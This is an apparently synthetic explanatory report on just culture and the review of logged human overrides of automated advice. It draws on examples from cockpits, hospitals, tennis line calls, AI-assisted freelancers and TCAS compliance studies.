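# Just culture and the non-punitive review of logged disagreements between people and automation

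## What a logged disagreement is and what just culture promises

Pilots and clinicians work with automated systems that warn them, advise them or act for them, and many of these systems record what the person does next. An *override* is a decision contrary to what an automated system advised or was set to do. A *logged disagreement* is the system's record of an override together with its own output. *Just culture* is a policy of not punishing people for honest errors or reasonable decisions. It does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Airlines and hospitals adopted it to learn from mistakes that staff would otherwise have good reason to hide.

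### An override in a cockpit and one in a hospital

Suppose an airliner is descending in clear daylight towards an airport among hills when its ground-proximity warning system, which alerts crews when terrain is dangerously close, sounds an alarm. The captain sees the ridge ahead, judges that the aircraft will clear it comfortably, and continues the approach. If the aircraft carries a quick access recorder, a unit that stores flight data for easy retrieval, the file can hold the warning alongside the height, speed and rate of descent. According to *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance to airlines from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, such recorders sometimes support over 2,000 parameters, most of them normally sampled once a second. Those parameters do not include what the captain could see or why she continued.

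The hospital case adapts a scenario that David Marx wrote for health care executives in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001). A technologist in a blood bank opens a patient's record, and the computer warns her that the patient has autologous units on hold, which is blood the patient gave in advance for their own use. She goes to the refrigerator, finds that the bag is leaking, and prepares blood from other donors instead. Suppose the computer stores the warning, the time, her login and the units she matched to the patient. In Marx's original, there is no leak. The technologist reads the same warning, stops to help a colleague, forgets what she went to fetch and takes donor blood by mistake. She never decided to override the warning, but her log entry would be identical. Some apparent disagreements in a log are therefore cases of forgetfulness, and only the person involved can tell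 a reviewer which it was.

### The four cases

Each time a machine gives advice, the person either follows it or overrides it, and the machine is either right or wrong.

| | The machine was right | The machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person followed it** | Sound agreement | Missed machine error |
| **The person overrode it** | Wrong override | Justified override |

The person makes a mistake in two of the four cells, either by rejecting good advice (a *wrong override*) or by accepting bad advice (a *missed machine error*). Unless people get better at telling good advice from bad, fewer mistakes of one kind tend to mean more of the other. For example, a technologist who distrusts every warning will catch the false ones but ignore some true ones.

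Disagreements fill only the bottom row. A hospital that stored only overrides would have no record of the machine errors that staff missed, because someone who follows bad advice doesn't disagree with it. In this report, an *override log* therefore covers agreements as well as overrides.

Placing a case in the grid also requires a finding about who was right, which the log rarely contains. If the aircraft clears the ridge, the captain may have judged well, or judged badly and been lucky.

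### What the law promises

*Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs how the European aviation industry reports and analyses safety events, defines just culture as one that does not punish front-line operators or others for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". Such a culture still does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

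The definition covers decisions as well as slips, so the captain does not lose its protection merely because she acted on purpose. Its test is whether her actions fit her experience and training, whatever the outcome, so a wrong override can be as well protected as a justified one. The phrase "wilful violations" is harder to apply, because an override is deliberate, and where a procedure obliges the crew to obey the machine, overriding it knowingly breaks a rule. Marx addressed the same difficulty in hospitals in PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview for a US government patient-safety site. He said that some violations of policy will be the right thing to do, and that an organisation has to support non-compliance in some cases. Reviewers have to separate defensible departures from reckless ones when they hear each case.

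The European Union regulation applies this definition to employers by forbidding them to subject staff who report an event, or who are mentioned in a report, to "any prejudice" because of information the reporter supplied. The exceptions are wilful misconduct, and a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each organisation must also consult its staff representatives and then adopt internal rules for applying just culture.

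The employer's duty concerns information supplied by a reporter, whom the regulation defines as a natural person. A disagreement that only a machine recorded, as in an override log, therefore seems to fall outside the duty, and any protection has to come from another rule or agreement. Even for ordinary reports, the European Commission noted difficulties in implementation when it reviewed the regulation, especially with the just-culture provisions.

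### Neither blame-free nor anonymous

The idea of just culture predates the regulation. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) argued that an organisation that has had no recent accident can stay wary only by collecting data on incidents and near misses. Much of that data has to come from the people in direct contact with the hazards, who will not report their own errors unless they trust how the organisation handles blame. Reason therefore treated just culture as the part of a larger safety culture on which honest reporting depends.

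Reason thought a "no-blame" culture was neither feasible nor desirable, because a small proportion of unsafe acts, such as sabotage, substance abuse or reckless non-compliance, deserve sanctions. An amnesty that covered these acts would violate natural justice and lack credibility with the workforce, whose trust the policy is meant to win.

Anonymity protects people by preventing the organisation from knowing whom to punish, while just culture sets out how it should treat people it can identify. British Airways, as Reason described it, used both. Its pilots had to file Air Safety Reports under their own names, and a standing order promised discipline only in rare cases, where no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have acted as the pilot did. A separate programme scanned the flight recorders for events outside safe norms and kept the crews' identities from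 management. When an event was serious enough, the pilots' union representative discussed it with the crew but still withheld their names from management.

Named reports more than trebled between 1990, when the scheme began, and 1995, and Reason took this growth as a sign that the promise worked. The increase is consistent with his account but cannot prove it, because filings might have climbed in the first years of any new scheme, and he offered no comparison with an airline that had made no such promise.

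Marx applied the argument to hospitals four years later. The American Nurses Association's *Just Culture* credits his 2001 report with the first use of the term, although Reason had already used it in 1997, and Marx told PSNet that the concept was familiar in other industries before it reached health care. His report added close attention to discipline. Marx wrote that most corporate disciplinary systems in effect prohibit human error, because an honest mistake that harms a patient can lead to punishment. Yet he also thought that no organisation could accept a system in which staff might report any conduct with impunity. He asked executives where to draw the disciplinary line.

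Hospitals and airlines had approached that line differently. According to Marx, aviation first concentrated on protecting people who report, and was slower to hold people accountable for everyday choices. Hospitals already faced a tension between the two aims. He gave the example of hand hygiene, where a manager who finds that only 60 per cent of staff comply has to address individual choices as well as the design of the ward.

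### Flight-data monitoring and hospital incident review

*Flight-data monitoring* (FDM) is the routine analysis of recorded data from ordinary flights. The voluntary US version is called *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (FOQA). Airline staff retrieve the data, and software flags values beyond limits the airline has set, such as a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute on approach. A team with members from the airline and the pilot group then checks whether each flagged event is a real departure from normal operation. The FAA gives the example of an aircraft that strays far from the radio beam marking its runway's centreline because the crew are making a sidestep approach, in which they line up with one runway and land on a parallel one. The recorded deviation is accurate, but nothing went wrong. Most of the value comes from combining data from many flights. For example, high descent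 rates across every fleet at one airport point to a problem with the airport or its procedures more than with any crew.

Flight-data analysis goes back to work at British Airways and TAP Air Portugal in the early 1960s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004). About 25 airlines had programmes in 1993, and about 70 had fully operational ones by September 2002. From January 2005 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, made such analysis a standard for aircraft above 27,000 kilograms, on condition that the programmes were non-punitive and protected the sources of the data. Under a non-punitive programme, for instance, an airline does not use the data to discipline a pilot. The letters of agreement that airlines typically sign with pilots' unions make exceptions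 for wilful misconduct and serious violations of standard procedure. These exceptions are much the same as those in the European definition of just culture, but here they apply to data recorded by a machine.

Hospital incident review traditionally starts when a nurse, technologist or doctor reports an error, an injury to a patient or a near miss. The hospital then analyses the reports to find out what in the organisation of the work made the event likely. Marx wrote his primer to support one such scheme, a reporting system for blood transfusion, and said its effectiveness depended on people's willingness to report. As evidence that they were often unwilling, he cited Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who had testified to the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3 per cent of major errors. Marx added that health care workers often report only what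 they cannot conceal. Leape's estimate is decades old and Marx did not explain how Leape reached it, so it is better evidence of how reformers saw the problem than of its exact size.

A recorder captures the descent whether or not the pilot agrees, but the reviewers still need her account of it. Under the US programme they can reach her only through a *gatekeeper*, usually a member of the pilots' association, who alone can link the data to a crew. What she tells them depends on what she expects to happen afterwards. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted a committee developing a flight-data programme for corporate aircraft, which warned that many of the potential benefits could not be achieved if the data could justify punitive action against pilots.

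Another of Marx's scenarios suggests what a frightened person would leave out of an account. A phlebotomist, whose job is to draw blood, knows that she must label the tubes at the bedside. The bright lights annoy her patient, so she quickly turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station. There she mistakenly puts her patient's name on someone else's tube, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to the wrong blood. Marx asked whether she would have described what she did if she had known that a deliberate breach of procedure would bring discipline, or would have said that she followed the rules and had no idea how the mix-up happened. The second account would leave the hospital with a record of the harm but not of its cause.

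### The question

When overrides are logged automatically, a person cannot keep quiet about one but can still choose not to override at all. An organisation needs the log to find out when the machine errs and when the person does, yet people who know about the log may stop disagreeing with the machine. A *chilling effect* is a fall in justified overrides caused by fear of how the record may be used.

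Two sources give reason to take the possibility seriously, though neither measures it. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from the European air traffic management organisation, reprints a manifesto which states that unfair blame reduces reporting and also "adversely affects healthy judgements about risks" in everyday work. The manifesto is a statement of principle and offers no data for that claim. A 2002 handbook from the Global Aviation Information Network, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, lists deterring non-standard behaviour among the merits of a successful flight-data programme. That is a gain when the behaviour is a rushed approach, but an override can also be non-standard, so such a programme might deter overrides too.

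Invented numbers can illustrate how a chilling effect would change the grid. Suppose a machine gives advice 1,000 times and is wrong 50 times. Staff override it 60 times, 40 of them justified and 20 wrong, which leaves 10 machine errors missed. If fear of the log then halves both kinds of override, wrong overrides fall from 20 to 10, but missed machine errors rise from 10 to 30, so total mistakes rise from 30 to 40. The rate at which staff agree with the machine also rises, from 94 to 97 per cent, and a manager who watched only that figure could mistake the change for progress.

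## How being recorded changes the decision to override

Fear of being logged can make a person override the machine less often even when her opinion of it stays the same, because she wants to be surer that it is wrong before she acts. How much surer depends on the consequences she would personally face for overriding wrongly and for wrongly failing to override.

### The override threshold

Suppose a clinician thinks a machine's advice is wrong with probability p. The patient suffers the same harm, L, whether she overrides good advice or follows bad advice. She also faces a personal penalty of k for a wrong override, perhaps a disciplinary hearing, and m for missing a machine error. She counts harm to the patient in full and measures it on the same scale as her own penalties.

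An override is a mistake only if the machine is right, which has probability 1 − p, so overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)(L + k). Following has an expected cost of p(L + m). She does better to override when

(1 − p)(L + k) < p(L + m),

which rearranges to

p > (L + k) / (2L + k + m).

The fraction on the right is her *override threshold*, the probability of machine error above which overriding pays. With L = 10 it takes these values:

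| Extra cost of a wrong override (k) | Extra cost of a missed machine error (m) | Override threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

With no personal consequences, she overrides whenever she thinks the machine is more likely wrong than right. This is also the best rule for patients, because wrongly overriding and wrongly following the machine harm them equally. A penalty of 10 for wrong overrides raises the chance of machine error at which she overrides from 0.5 to 0.67. In 100 cases where she accurately puts that chance at 0.6, she would make 40 mistakes by always overriding and 60 by always following. The penalty leads her to follow, so she makes 20 more mistakes. When she is 90 per cent sure that the machine is wrong, she overrides with or without the penalty, so a moderate penalty prevents only the doubtful overrides.

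Protecting staff from punishment for only one kind of mistake also distorts their judgment. A hospital that never punishes overrides but disciplines staff who follow bad advice sets k at 0 and m at 10. This lowers the threshold to 0.33, so a clinician will override some advice that she thinks is probably right. If a hospital instead disciplines wrong overrides but accepts "I did what the system advised" as a complete defence, the threshold rises to 0.67. Equal penalties return the threshold to 0.50, but they also give staff a reason to hide both kinds of mistake.

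Her decision depends on the expected penalty, so an even chance of a penalty of 20 counts the same as a certain penalty of 10. If the hospital logs only overrides, it will find wrong overrides more easily than missed machine errors, and k will exceed m even under a disciplinary code that treats the two alike. This is another reason for the log to include agreements.

The two mistakes often do unequal harm. A captain who ignores a genuine terrain warning may hit a hill, while one who obeys a false warning may only have to repeat the approach. If these harms are 90 and 10, a captain who faces no personal penalties should override only when more than 90% sure the warning is false. Overrides of such a warning should therefore be rare, and their rarity is not evidence that captains fear punishment. Personal penalties for the two mistakes leave this threshold unchanged only if they are also in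 a ratio of nine to one.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a more general model, in which a person has private information about a case and suffers an extra loss if she overrides the machine's recommendation and is wrong. When the two mistakes do equal harm, the model's threshold is the one above with m = 0. They show that the extra loss makes people follow the recommendation too often, so they make too little use of information the machine lacks. Their decisions can then be worse than if they had received no recommendation.

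The paper is theoretical and does not measure the extra loss. Doctors who have harmed a patient may need to show that they followed accepted practice, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect a deviation from an algorithmic standard to attract more scrutiny. They expect this scrutiny to be greater for a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease, which may lead to a lawsuit, than for one who orders a needless test despite a reassuring score, which may annoy an insurer. If they are right, a chilling effect should appear mainly when people override warnings, and much less when they are more cautious than the machine.

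Part of the extra loss may be psychological. People tend to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, and McLaughlin and Spiess show that the same extra loss arises if a person treats the recommendation as her reference point. If she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she behaves as though k equals L, so her threshold is 0.67 even if nobody would penalise her. An organisation that abolished every penalty might therefore still see too few overrides.

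McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed burden, d, on every override, correct or not, such as a long form or a call for permission. With equal harms, the threshold becomes 1/2 + d/(2L). When L is 10, a burden of 4 raises the threshold to 0.70, and a burden of 10 raises it to 1, so the clinician follows the machine even when she is certain that it is wrong. A penalty for wrong overrides alone can never have that effect, because a clinician who is certain does not expect to be penalized. Paperwork can therefore prevent overrides that such a penalty would not, even if nobody intends the paperwork as a punishment.

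### Tennis officials under Hawk-Eye review

Tennis can be used to test whether people decide differently when their decisions can be reviewed, because cameras can establish afterwards who was right. From March 2006, players at some professional tournaments could challenge an official's call. Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the ball's path, then decided the challenge, and the crowd saw the result on a screen.

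Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared tennis officials' initial calls with and without Hawk-Eye review. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, which gave the researchers 109 matches without review and 589 with it. They treated Hawk-Eye's readings as correct because its maker reports an average error of 3.6 mm. This let them count mistakes that no player challenged, which is rarely possible in medicine.

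A mistaken "out" call causes tennis officials more trouble than a mistaken "in" call. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the winner of the point is clear. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that ruling too. Officials under review should therefore want to be surer before they call a ball out.

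Tennis officials called close balls "in" more often when their calls could be reviewed. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm (a tennis ball is 67 mm wide), officials mistakenly called "in" about 25 per cent of the time without review and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. Among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Yet within 100 mm of the line, review corrected 34 per cent of mistaken "in" calls and only 22 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. Officials shifted towards the mistake that was more likely to be corrected, so they seem to have cared more about the trouble a reversal caused than about how likely it was.

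Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials grew careless because the machine would catch their errors. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, the overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, a difference that could be due to chance. But for serves landing within 20 mm of a line, among the hardest calls in the sport, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32 per cent.

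The shift also changes the value of review. Almog and colleagues estimated the benefit in two ways, first by applying Hawk-Eye's rate of correction to the pattern of mistakes from before review, and then by using the calls that officials made under review. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful and corrections had no downside, the second estimate was about 32 per cent larger. If a mistaken "in" call was more than roughly four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call, the second estimate was smaller. A hospital that forecasts the value of an override log from decisions made before the log existed could therefore overestimate or underestimate it.

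Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. The main estimate is the difference between the change in errors just outside the line and the change just inside it, which was about 14.5 points. When the researchers kept only events they could observe both with and without review, the difference shrank to 10.2 points and, with the smaller sample, could have been due to chance.

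Evidence from within matches supports the same conclusion. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials were 11.5 points more likely to call later close balls "in" than after it upheld one. After it reversed an "in" call, they shifted towards "out" by 6.7 points compared with after it upheld one, although that estimate is less certain. Players choose what to challenge, so these associations cannot establish a cause. According to Almog and colleagues, researchers have since found similar shifts among umpires under the challenge system that Major League Baseball introduced in 2026.

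The tennis officials made each call before they saw the machine's, so they were not overriding it. The study therefore shows how people respond to later correction, which is only one of the things an override log may lead to. It also cannot separate the effects of embarrassment, a wish to avoid arguments, and learning, since officials may have used the reversals to improve their calls.

Formal discipline is an unlikely explanation for umpires calling more balls in under Hawk-Eye review. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do so. Tennis authorities did not change how they graded officials, and for the first couple of years they left Hawk-Eye's measurements out of the assessments. Something other than a sanction seems to have influenced the umpires, and a promise not to punish them would not have removed it. A confidential log should cause less embarrassment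 than a stadium screen, but colleagues and managers still see it.

### Being seen to follow the machine

Being observed can also make people rely less on the machine. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online labour marketplace, to categorise images with advice from an AI. Workers gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human-resources specialist would rate the workers afterwards, and 30 per cent would receive an offer to repeat the job at double the pay.

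Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see. For workers in the control group, the specialist would see only the accuracy of their final answers. For others, the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. Everyone knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate a worker would be if they did the same AI-assisted task again.

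Workers in the control group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases. Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched in 26.2 per cent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They became no better at choosing when to accept advice, and they rejected more good advice. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

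The workers seem to have feared that switching would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgment. When Almog let them choose a trait for their public feedback, the share who chose confidence in their judgment more than doubled if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. Telling the workers that the specialist had been reassured about their good record did not restore their use of the advice.

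The workers had reason to fear that switching to the AI's answer would count against them. In a follow-up job, Almog asked returning workers to rate one another and tied each worker's pay to the accuracy of the person he later paired them with. They still marked each other down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

Making reliance visible lowered workers' threshold for overriding, so they rejected advice that they would otherwise have taken. The experiment isolates the effect of visibility well, because Almog assigned it at random and held the task and the pay constant. It is weaker evidence about hospital logs, because the specialist saw how often workers accepted advice and how accurate they were, but never an individual override that had turned out badly, and no worker risked discipline.

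In other settings, the machine's advice protects people from blame. Almog and colleagues cite the economist Alex Albright's 2026 study of bail decisions, which found that lenient recommendations affected what judges did even when the information about risk stayed the same. Such a recommendation may protect a judge who releases someone, because she can point to it if the release goes wrong. This lowers m for a judge who is inclined to follow a lenient recommendation.

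Following a risk score can protect a judge from blame, but *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), found that judges often override the scores. It found that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also found little evidence on when overrides make decisions better or worse, so a high override rate does not show that judges are using their independence well.

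The evidence from the freelancers and the judges suggests that a log's effect depends on what its readers will hold against the person being recorded. A supervisor may suspect laziness after seeing near-total agreement with the automation, or recklessness after seeing an override followed by an injury. Staff will adjust to whichever suspicion they expect, so the same log could lead to too many overrides in one department and too few in another.

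### Accountability and checking

The threshold calculation takes p as given, but a person's estimate of p depends on how carefully she checks the machine. Recording might improve her judgment by making her check more carefully, even if it also makes her more cautious about acting on what she finds.

People miss machine errors when they have nothing to fear. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students did tasks that resembled monitoring an aircraft. Half had an automated aid that gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time. They knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and map were always accurate. On six occasions, the aid recommended an action that those instruments contradicted. These students followed the bad advice 3.92 times on average, and only one never followed it.

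Skitka describes no penalty for overriding. The students either did not look at the instruments or looked and discounted them. In a workplace with an override log, some missed machine errors will also come from inattention or misplaced trust, and an organisation that attributed all of them to fear of the log would overstate how much logging discourages overrides.

It is less clear whether accountability improves checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights where they could follow faulty automation or miss events it had failed to report. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on what they did. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same association among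 students and commercial pilots. The researchers had not assigned that feeling, so the association may arise because conscientious people are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more favourable result from a small experiment. In it, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the experimenters had made them accountable. This supports the idea that people can compensate for a poor machine when they expect to answer for the result. It is weak evidence about professionals, who are already accountable in many ways without a log.

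Research outside automation helps explain why the results differ. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The useful kind applies before people decide and makes them answerable to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. They must also feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Under those conditions, people cannot simply say what the audience wants to hear, so they examine their own reasoning.

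An override log meets some of these conditions and may fail others. Staff know about it before they decide, but they can often guess what its readers think. A hospital that has bought a prediction tool and trained everyone to use it has strongly hinted that it expects the tool to be right, so the easiest way for staff to satisfy the log's readers is to agree with the tool.

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (*process accountability*) or for how it turned out (*outcome accountability*). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, reviewed experiments on the two, including those that Lerner and Tetlock surveyed in 1999. Process accountability gave better results in most of them, leading people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities more accurately and abandon failing projects sooner. One proposed reason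 is that outcome accountability causes enough stress to make thinking rigid, whereas people who answer for their process feel safe as long as they can defend it.

*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) describes three studies in which people combined several cues into a judgment. Process accountability helped in the simpler tasks, but its advantage did not extend to complex ones, in which the meaning of one cue depends on the others. Many clinical overrides are probably complex in this way. For example, a nurse may distrust a reassuring score because of how a patient's colour, breathing and history fit together.

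Patil and colleagues raise a more serious problem with applying these results to override logs. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they looked for reasoning that anyone would accept. In organisations, people usually know the approved procedures, and process accountability may encourage them to conform even when those procedures are defective. If the approved procedure is to follow the machine, a reviewer who asks whether a nurse followed procedure is checking only whether she did what the machine recommended.

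Outcome accountability can instead make people more likely to depart from a rule. Patil and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who gave people an explicit rule for a task that involved probabilities. Those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and tried to do better by other means. Patil and colleagues take this as evidence that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. An override log that encourages people to drop a rule helps only when their alternative is better.

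Wording may also affect how people respond. According to Patil and colleagues, changing a few words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or curiosity into an accusation. They suspect that some of the benefit credited to process accountability came from the respect implied by an experimenter's invitation to explain. If so, asking a nurse to help reviewers understand why she saw a case differently could have a different effect from telling her to justify an override, even though both requests concern the same log entry.

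### Allegations of punishment for overriding

None of these experiments threatened anyone's job. The evidence on actual sanctions is much weaker, and some of it comes from people campaigning to change the law. In October 2025, US senator Edward Markey introduced the Right to Override Act, which would require health care facilities and health plans to let staff override AI systems that recommend clinical decisions. His office wrote in a press release, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), that clinicians are often unable to override AI decisions or can face sanctions if they do. National Nurses United, a union, endorsed the bill and called its protections for nurses critical.

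At a Senate hearing that MeriTalk reported, Markey said he had heard of nurses who needed permission from a supervisor "three floors away" to override clinical software, and of health care workers whose employers had sanctioned them for departing from an algorithm. Neither the release nor the report of the hearing names a hospital, a worker or a system, or gives an employer's side. The claims are a good reason to investigate, but they cannot show how often such sanctions occur or whether they have changed anyone's decisions.

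The two complaints also describe different deterrents. Finding a supervisor takes time whether or not the nurse is right, so it works like the flat term in the threshold calculation. On a busy ward it could stop her from correcting an error she is certain of, even if nobody keeps a log or punishes anyone. A sanction for departing from an algorithm works like k if it falls only on wrong overrides, and like the flat term if it falls on all of them. If a hospital introduced a log, a permission rule and a disciplinary policy together and overrides then fell, nobody could tell from the fall which of them was responsible.

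According to MeriTalk, the bill would protect staff who override and keep them anonymous. Both measures should lower k. But if staff who follow bad advice in good faith don't get similar protection, m will stay the same, and the threshold could fall below the level that is best for patients. Hiding names from the people who review the log would also prevent them from asking someone like the blood-bank technologist whether she overrode a warning or forgot it.

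## Choosing what to record and which cases to review

The blood-bank technologist can explain her log entry only if someone picks it out and asks her. Aircraft recorders and hospital computers store far more than any team can read, so an organisation needs a rule for choosing which events to review. The rule affects fairness as well as workload, because it determines who has to account for a decision.

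### From a stream of data to an event

Flight-data analysts record an *event* when a flight goes outside a set limit. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, these limits may come from the flight manual, the airline's standard operating procedures or good airmanship. An airline typically starts with a core set of events based on its own assessment of its most serious risks.

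The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* gives the example of a loss of height in the initial climb, between 20 feet above the ground and 400 feet above the airfield. The airline has to turn this description into a test a computer can run. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, divides that work into identifying the data, verifying the parameters, defining a search window, writing the trigger logic and setting severity levels. Here the main parameter is height, and the search window runs from 20 to 400 feet. The airline might trigger an event when the aircraft loses more than 30 feet inside the window, and assign a higher severity if the loss exceeds 100 feet. Those two limits are invented, since the guidance leaves each operator to set its own.

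L3Harris' *Setting your thresholds* (2021), an article from a company that sells flight-data services, describes three ways to choose a limit. An airline can base it on its procedures, on the spread of its own past data, or on the experience of operators with similar fleets. The choice affects which crews get flagged. If most crews in a fleet descend too fast, a limit based on the procedures will flag most of them, while one based on the fleet's past data will let typical fast descents pass as normal.

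Limits also change over time. Oman CAA's *Flight Data Monitoring Programme (FDMP/FOQA) Manual* (2026), a checklist for airlines, calls for documented approval of every change to an event definition or threshold. Without that record, an airline that lowered its height-loss limit from 30 feet to 20 could mistake the extra events for worse flying.

An analyst then has to check that the event happened. If the recorded height drops by 60 feet in one second while the vertical acceleration hardly changes, the sensor has probably failed, and nobody should question the crew. The UK CAA's *CAP 739* (2013) warns analysts to watch for bad data and for datum errors, which arise when a value is measured from the wrong reference point. Under the UK government's *RA1208 Issue 2*, a rule for military aviation, sensor failures go to the engineers through the ordinary defect-reporting channels. An override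 log needs the same check, because a shared login can attribute a decision to the wrong nurse, and a computer can log a warning that never appeared on the screen.

### Resolution advisories

The closest aviation equivalent to overriding AI advice involves the collision-avoidance system, TCAS. It tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft and, when it calculates a risk of collision, issues a *resolution advisory* (RA), an instruction to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control vertical speed. TCAS does not account for the pilot's intentions or air traffic control clearances.

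According to IATA and EUROCONTROL's guidance for airlines, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), a pilot should begin responding to a first resolution advisory (RA) within 5 seconds, then change the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. The pilot must follow the RA even if a controller has given a conflicting instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings take precedence over an RA, so an analyst who sees only the RA could mistake a correct decision for disobedience.

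An acceleration of 0.25 g changes vertical speed by about 483 feet per minute every second. If a level aircraft receives a TCAS RA to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, the change takes 1,500 ÷ 483, or 3.1 seconds. A pilot who follows the guidance exactly starts the maneuver 5 seconds after the RA and reaches the required rate at 8.1 seconds. If she was climbing at 1,500 feet per minute when the RA sounded, she needs 11.2 seconds.

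In a study for EUROCONTROL, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe. Aircraft transponders report resolution advisories (RAs) to ground stations, so the researchers could find cases whether or not a pilot had reported them. From more than nine million flight hours, they selected 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond.

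They judged the responses in two ways. Under Method A, the analyst compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the RA with the required rate, allowing a shortfall of 300 feet per minute. This method does not account for what the aircraft was doing when the RA began. Under Method B, the analyst calculates the vertical speed an ideal pilot would have reached by then, given a 5-second reaction time and an acceleration of 0.25 g. A pilot who has reached that speed counts as following the RA, even if the aircraft has not yet reached the required rate.

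The difference matters most for instructions to level off, which made up 65 per cent of the RAs. TCAS often issues one when an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies 1,000 feet above that altitude. Suppose the first aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a typical rate in these encounters. After 8 seconds, an ideal pilot has been reducing the climb for only 3 seconds and is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Under Method A, her response doesn't count as following the RA and may even count as opposite to the instruction. Under Method B, a response counts as opposite only if the pilot changes the vertical speed in the wrong direction.

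Michalski and Drozdowski could not judge 144 RAs that only prohibited certain vertical speeds, because the radar messages omitted the limits. Leaving out another three that told pilots to maintain their vertical speed, their counts allow a comparison of the two methods on the same 1,029 RAs:

| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%), including no response | 318 (31%) |
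| No response | Included above | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

The results also depend on when compliance is measured. Among the RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds, Method A counts 55 per cent as followed at 12 seconds and Method B counts 54 per cent. Much of what Method A counts as disobedience at 8 seconds is therefore a response still in progress.

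*Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, reports a third compliance figure from the same study, with crews reacting correctly in only 58.7 per cent of cases. It credits the April 2021 edition, which used both methods, so the edition's date does not explain the number. The figure matches Method B at 8 seconds for airline and cargo flights alone, where pilots followed 468 of 798 RAs. The article's figure of 33.7 per cent for climb and descend RAs fits the same subset.

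Under Method A, pilots followed only 324 of those 798 RAs, or 41 per cent. Leaving out business jets, military aircraft and other operators therefore raises the strict figure by about 3 percentage points, and changing the method adds another 18. The change of method leaves a review team with 144 fewer cases in which to ask a crew why they did not comply.

The label attached to a response can matter more than the overall rate, because a pilot suspected of flying towards the other aircraft faces a much graver conversation than one who levelled off a few seconds late. In December 2020, before Method B was published, the international pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, told their members in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* that 34 per cent of the RAs had led to manoeuvres in the opposite direction, the most dangerous response. Under Method B the share is 1 per cent.

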